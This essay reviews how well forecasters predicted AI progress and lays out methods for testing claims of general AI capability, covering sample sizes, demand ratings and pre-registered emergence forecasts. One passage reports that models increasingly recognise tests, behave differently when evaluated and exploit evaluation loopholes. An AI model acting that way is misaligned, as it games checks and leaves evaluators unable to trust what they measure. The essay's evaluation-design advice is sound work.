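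Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Together with three benchmark forecasts that missed in the same direction, this suggests that the participants were too cautious. The Olympiad result alone wouldn't prove much, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries.

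### Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which predicted the scores of AI agents in January 2026. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models over time. These ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores:

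$$\text{Elo} = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f).$$

Here $t$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the other letters are constants fitted to past results. In tests on older data, the method's typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points. Some of those tests covered only two months, but the new forecast had to cover almost a year.

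Around the same time, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict scores for the end of 2025. The results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very fast progress.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
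| Cybench (hacking contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches what human experts achieved. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. That was within their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033, though few results would fall outside an interval that wide. Comparing their forecast of 0.73 with the actual score of 1.13 is also a little unfair, because they based the forecast on tests with little effort to elicit the models' best performance, and the actual score comes from a later model on only five of the seven tasks.

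They also forecast that agents with a simple harness would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified. This forecast can't be checked against record scores, because those come from better set-ups. The set-up already made a large difference in their data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" warned that its forecasts might be too conservative because its method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench but too high for SWE-bench Verified. The AI 2027 scenario also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

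Broken tasks may explain part of this. Epoch AI doubted it, partly because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit implies a practical maximum nearer 84%, unless models had memorized some of the fixes. If so, a forecast of 87% or 88% was almost impossible to meet, however good the models became. Broken tasks can't explain all of AI 2027's error, since 74.5% is well below either limit.

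### Revenue and public concern

AI Digest's readers were less accurate in forecasting events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

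Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion starting from Epoch's figure. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than forecast. The respondents were among the people most bullish about AI, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

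### How AI 2027 did in its first year

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July 2026 update moved the estimate closer to 75%.

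The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category, such as compute or revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about compute, where the predictions did well. The group sensibly chose the lower figure, which gives compute less weight.

It was more generous about time horizons. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group first published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the right grade for the forecast because readers saw the published curve, though the higher one is useful for judging the model.

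The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centers. In its view, the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, which the group had scored at only 17%. Two AI 2027 authors replied that this score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. They believe the speedup grew about as fast as predicted, but from a lower level.

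The group estimates that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. If the speedup keeps growing at the predicted rate, the scenario is less than a year late, which is far better than the 17% figure suggests. However, the dramatic events of AI 2027 depend on this speedup, and it is the quantity the group can measure least well. Nobody can observe it directly, and METR's trial showed how badly developers judge the effect of AI on their own work.

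AI 2027 described faster progress than its authors thought most likely. One of them wrote in a discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is therefore unsurprising given his forecast. The slower pace is still fair grounds for criticizing anyone who presented the scenario as the most likely course of events.

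The grading also covers only the scenario's least eventful year. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that AI 2027 combines two forecasts, one of fairly steady progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards. Getting the first right would be only weak evidence for the second.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of several hundred AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies predict.

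So far the panel has underestimated AI test scores. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

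A reader pointed out that this set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models together had already solved three. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so two lucky solutions could have doubled a score of 14%. The experts' forecast was too low under the rules of the question, but 15 problems are too few to conclude that five years of progress happened in a few weeks.

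In spring 2026, the expert panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics outside benchmarks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened with the Navier–Stokes proof, less than a year after the paper's publication and about 14 years before the deadline. Aidan McLau had given the same 60% chance to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving such a problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that prediction as false, and the proof came about eight months after his deadline.

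### Skeptics under the same rule

*2025 in AI predictions* also lists optimists who were clearly wrong. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. No company demonstrated a system that could do five, so Marcus appears to have been right, but the prediction was fairly safe. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus also says that AGI won't arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which can't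 be confirmed until the term ends in January 2029.

Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* gives a longer list of predictions for the end of 2027. One is that AI still won't produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. The mathematical proofs of 2026 already count strongly against this, unless one excludes mathematics or credits the proofs to the people involved. An author of AI 2027, the best-known scenario of fast AI progress, commented on the list and agreed with this prediction, and so was also too cautious.

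Other items on Lunt's list are impossible to score. He predicts that he will "still believe" AI improves his productivity by less than 25%, but he could believe that whatever AI's actual effect. He also predicts that language models will still be "very stupid", but doesn't say how to test that.

### Moving dates for general AI

Forecasts of general AI have mostly moved earlier, but they differ by decades:

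| Forecasters | What they were predicting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Full automation of labor | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2116 |
| AI Digest readers, around the start of 2025 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 |
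| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Within one year, the researchers' forecast for when AI would outperform people moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also report that forecasts for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, fell from about 50 years away to about five.

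The definitions vary a great deal. Metaculus's "weakly general" system mainly has to pass a few tests, while its first general AI system must also assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires outperforming a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

The institute's median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, because $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$. The experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median would fall around 2057.

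Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI Digest's readers and the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered nearly the same question, yet their medians are 17 years apart. The readers had seen another year or so of progress, but they had also chosen to take a survey run by a site devoted to rapid AI progress.

Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model gave dates that were much too late, mainly because it assumed that better algorithms improve efficiency by about 30% a year. A retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* puts the real rate at about 200%. At that rate, efficiency grows 243-fold over five years, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware were close.

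The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Were scores underestimated and effects overestimated?

A common summary of this record is that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate AI's effects on the world. The claim about scores holds for most of the broad panels, including the 2021 forecasters, the 2022 tournament and the institute's experts. It is less accurate for people who follow AI closely. On AI Digest's five benchmarks, the median forecast was clearly too low on two, almost exact on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

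People seem to have underestimated how much customers would spend on AI and overestimated how quickly it would change other people's jobs and opinions, though this is a guess from a handful of cases, several of them from the same year. Even AI 2027 slightly underestimated revenue, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Hinton overestimated AI's effect on radiology, and AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern about AI. The experts in METR's first trial expected AI to speed developers up, but it slowed them down.

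Some outcomes are also hard to classify. AI Digest's readers gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts their forecast as underestimating the danger. But the rating is OpenAI's own judgment of its model, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from models of that period.

Any collection of old predictions is a biased sample. People repeat Simon's and Hinton's because they are embarrassing, and don't quote researchers who declined to name a date. People also single out successes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, for getting almost everything right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years later than it did, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear.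 The record is impressive, but the blog's author also worked on AI 2027, and many less successful scenarios from 2021 are no longer read.

The choice of questions can make forecasters look too cautious about scores. People tend to write questions about tests that models currently fail and that companies are competing to pass. Benchmarks without progress attract less attention, so correct forecasts of no progress may never get counted.

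For general AI, the bias is in the opposite direction. A prediction of AGI by 2025 has already failed, but a prediction of 2060 can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. So every AGI forecast that has failed so far was too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters were far too cautious. Short-term results also don't help much in choosing between the remaining dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected such machines later.

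## How to test a claim of general capability

People can test a company's claim that its current model already does a junior analyst's job, but they can't yet check a forecast that AI will do that job in 2030. The following procedure works equally well for testing a critic's claim that the current model can't do the job.

1. Restate the claim so that it names the model, its harness and settings, the kind of task, the success rate and the people or systems you are comparing it with. "AI can do analysis" is compatible with almost any result, so no test could count against it.
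2. Write down what result would refute the claim before you run anything. Otherwise it's easy to decide afterwards that the tasks were unfair or that a success was luck.
3. Draw fresh tasks at random from the work the claim is about. If you choose them yourself, you'll probably favor tasks that are easy to describe and grade.
4. Keep the tasks secret until the test, so that no developer can train on them.
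5. Make a serious effort to get the model's best performance, and report what you tried. Tune the prompts on separate practice tasks, because tuning them on the test tasks would inflate the score. The VERSIO-AI checklist covers most of what to report.
6. Ask the people who would use the work to judge it, without telling them who or what produced it. Include some human work, since METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches too.
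7. Run each task several times and report how much the results vary, because one run may have been lucky.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often. The tasks should therefore look like ordinary requests, and someone should read the record of what the model did in at least a sample of its successes.

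### An invented example: "this model can do junior analysts' work"

Suppose a company claims that its model can do a first-year analyst's work, citing a score of 80% on a finance benchmark. A tester might restate this as a claim that the model completes at least 80% of the written assignments investment firms give first-year analysts, well enough for the manager to use the work. The restated claim would also specify that the model runs in the company's own product, with access to the client's files and the highest reasoning setting. If the company objects that it never promised 80%, it should name another figure before the test.

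The tester decides that the claim fails if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 80%. Several firms provide lists of last month's assignments, and the tester draws 40 at random. The managers accept the model's work on 20 of them. The interval is

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.155,$$

or about 35% to 65%. This refutes the restated claim. If the model could really complete 80% of such assignments, it would succeed on 20 or fewer out of 40 only about once in 46,000 tests. The result also refutes a critic who said that the model could do at most a fifth of this work.

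If a model succeeds on only half of the firms' tasks, its benchmark score may still accurately measure how it does on benchmark questions. The model could also still be useful to the firms, since a manager who can spot bad work quickly might save a lot of time with it. The company can argue that a better harness would have helped, but it would have to demonstrate this on new tasks.

The test doesn't yet show that the model is worse than a junior analyst either, because nobody has tested the analysts. Suppose analysts do the same 40 assignments and the managers accept 30. The model is then 25 percentage points behind, with a rough 95% interval of 5 to 45 points, so it's probably worse, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the managers accepted only 22 of the analysts' assignments, the test would show no clear difference between the model and the analysts, although both would fall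 short of 80%.

The tester may also notice that the managers accepted 14 of the model's 16 spreadsheet updates but only 6 of its 24 other assignments. Before claiming that the model can do spreadsheet updates, the tester should test it on a new set of them. Anyone who sorts 40 results into enough categories will find one that looks good by chance, and even taken at face value, 14 out of 16 is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 64% to 97%.

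### How many tasks a reliability claim needs

Forty tasks can easily refute a claim of 80%, but they can't establish a claim of 99%. Suppose a system fails a share $f$ of tasks. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent tasks without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

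The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0. A perfect record on 40 tasks therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 7.5%, so it supports a claim of about 92% reliability. Higher claims need far more tasks, especially if the system fails even once:

| Claimed success rate | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
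| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A system that only just meets the claim, with a true success rate of exactly 99%, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 300 tasks without a failure. A system at 99.9% has a 74% chance. Failing the test therefore means that the company hasn't established a 99% success rate, but it doesn't show that the true rate is lower.

Repeating the same tasks is not a substitute for finding more of them. If a tester runs $n$ tasks $k$ times each, the attempts are worth roughly

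$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

separate tasks, where $\rho$ is 0 if attempts at the same task are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. With 40 tasks, five attempts at each and $\rho = 0.8$, the 200 attempts are worth about 48 tasks. Three hundred invoices with the same layout have a similar problem, because a model that misreads the layout may get them all wrong.

Repeated runs are still worthwhile because they show which failures are unpredictable. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), 17.7% of tasks had mixed outcomes across repeated runs. If the same share applied to the analysts' 40 assignments, the model would pass about seven of them on some runs and fail them on others. A report should give the number of tasks the model passed every time, sometimes and never, since an average doesn't show this.

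### Predicting success from what a task demands

The analyst test covers only one kind of work, and nobody can run a separate test for every job. A claim of general capability also covers tasks nobody has tried yet, so a stronger test would be to predict which of those tasks a model will pass. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) presents a way to do this.

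Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a written guide with three examples per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4, but Zhou's team didn't test these rates on people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts the levels into estimated success rates for the world's population, which could make comparisons with "human level" more precise.

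GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample by hand and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. These five had helped write the rating guides, and outsiders might read them differently.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided the question doesn't demand more on any other scale. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only levels 2 and 1, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 or 5, it got 13.3%. Both results fit the same ability profile, though people could cite the first as evidence that the model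 can reason and the second as evidence that it can't.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It learns from each question's 18 ratings, how hard the answer is to guess, and whether the model answered correctly. It then estimates the model's chance of answering a new question correctly.

They measure these predictions with AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They also measure how far the estimated success rates are from the actual ones. Across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the averages were:

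| What the predictor faced | AUROC | Average error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The last row is the most relevant to a claim of general capability. The predictor still does much better than guessing, but it ranks a failure above a success about a quarter of the time. In the study's 2025 preprint, AUROC on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which developers now favor, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and too little overlap between the benchmarks' demands, both of which better data could fix. They also left out tasks with long answers or more than one valid answer, which would exclude much of an analyst's work.

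Microsoft's web page about the study, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models like GPT-4o. In the paper, 0.88 is the AUROC of the method's predictions for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and it fell to 0.85 on new tasks. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

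Agents are harder to predict. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted which coding tasks agents would complete, using the problem, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution. The predictions scored 0.76 to 0.84 on new tasks from benchmarks the predictor had seen, but at best 0.70 and 0.74 on two it hadn't. A live project doesn't have a reference solution yet, and when a language model rated SWE-bench Verified tasks from the problem description alone, the score fell from about 0.85 to 0.79.

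These scores also need a different baseline. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that if a test pools many agents, a predictor can score well just by knowing which agents are strong. On their data from 17 benchmarks, a predictor that treated every task as equally difficult still scored 0.715. When they compared predicted and actual difficulty directly, the rank correlation was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unseen ones. Their objection doesn't apply in the same way to Zhou and colleagues. They train one predictor per model, so treating all questions as equally difficult would give an AUROC of 0.5.

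*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) found that 15 model services ranked differently on benchmark abilities than on agent tasks. The benchmark abilities still helped predict agent performance for model families not used to fit the predictor, so they are useful evidence but not a replacement for testing the agents.

For now, demand ratings are most useful for planning a test and explaining its results. If the finance benchmark mostly requires level 2 skill at identifying relevant information and the firms' assignments require level 4, a tester should expect the model to score lower on the assignments. Krsteski and Meyer suggest checking tasks that prove harder than predicted for faults, and tasks that prove easier than predicted for signs that the model has seen them before.

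### Testing the word "emergent"

An ability is emergent in the 2022 sense if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. The best way to test a claim of emergence is to try to predict the larger model's performance before anyone measures it.

Suppose a developer expects its next model to gain an emergent ability to reconcile ledgers of ten lines each. It first fixes the metric, the share of ledgers with all ten lines right, because a choice of metric made afterwards can create or remove a jump. It then tests four smaller models on the same large set of ledgers, and also records the share of individual lines they get right. In this invented example, each model uses four times as much training compute as the one before:

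| Relative training compute | Lines right | Whole ledgers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 73% | 4% |
| 64 | 82% | 14% |
| 256 (forecast) | 88% | 28% |

The line scores follow an S-shaped curve, which gives a forecast of 88% for the next model. If mistakes on different lines are independent, the model will get $0.88^{10}$, or 28%, of whole ledgers right. The developer can check the independence assumption on the smaller models. It can also forecast the fourth model's score from the first three, to see how far off the method tends to be. Suppose these checks lead it to publish a range of 15% to 45%.

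The developer then trains the larger model. If it scores 31%, the ability has grown enormously since the smallest model, but "emergent" is the wrong word because the increase was forecast. If it scores 75%, the forecast was wrong and there is some reason to call the ability emergent. But another method might have predicted the result, so the developer should say which method failed instead of calling the ability unpredictable. Luck in training could also explain a miss, so a developer that can afford only one large run should publish a wider range.

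Publishing a dated record of the forecast prevents people from adjusting it later. The record should list every ability the developer made a forecast for, because about five of every 100 results would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance. A company that doesn't want to reveal its training plans can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast file (a short code that would change if anyone altered the file) and release the file after the test.

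Outsiders can forecast public benchmark scores, as Pimpale and colleagues did for agents, but they rarely have a series of smaller models trained on the same data as the large model, and they can't make anyone train the large one. Developers are much better placed to run this test, and they could show outsiders the forecast before training ends.

### Cost, secrecy and access

Running the model often costs less than paying people to do the same tasks for comparison. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average agent run on SWE-bench Verified, which is at most $1 for each of its 500 tasks. At that price, running 300 tasks five times each would cost at most $1,500, although longer tasks can cost much more. If each task takes a professional seven hours, the average for GDPval's tasks, one human attempt at all 300 would take 2,100 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work,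 not counting the time needed to judge the results. A forty-task comparison would take 280 hours. A small firm could reasonably test a claim of 80% this way, but it would struggle to test one of 99%.

Choosing tasks adaptively can save some of this work. Ge and colleagues tried a test that picks each task based on the agent's earlier results, favoring tasks the agent has about an even chance of passing. Their method started with a good estimate of the agent's ability, based on how its model and harness had done separately. Random selection needed about ten tasks to match that starting estimate, but it had caught up with the adaptive test by around 40 tasks. An adaptive test also doesn't directly give the agent's success rate on ordinary work, because it avoids tasks that are very easy or very hard for the agent.

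Keeping the tasks secret is difficult when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the tester has to send the tasks to the company. The tester can ask the company not to keep them, but it's safer to use each set only once. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks, which were common in both software benchmarks OpenAI audited. As a reasonable compromise, the tester can have a second reviewer check the tasks in confidence, then publish a fingerprint of them before the test and release the tasks afterwards.

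Anyone with a customer account can test a claim about a product already on sale, including the analyst claim. Testing an unreleased model, or one without its safety filters, requires the developer's cooperation unless the weights are public. Searching for contamination requires access to the training data. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to require some practices by law.

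Independent evaluators got substantial access in 2026, but on different terms. ARC Prize published its full results for GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses. METR had far more access during its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic than a customer account allows, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusion. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, examine the unredacted evidence and say whether it agrees.
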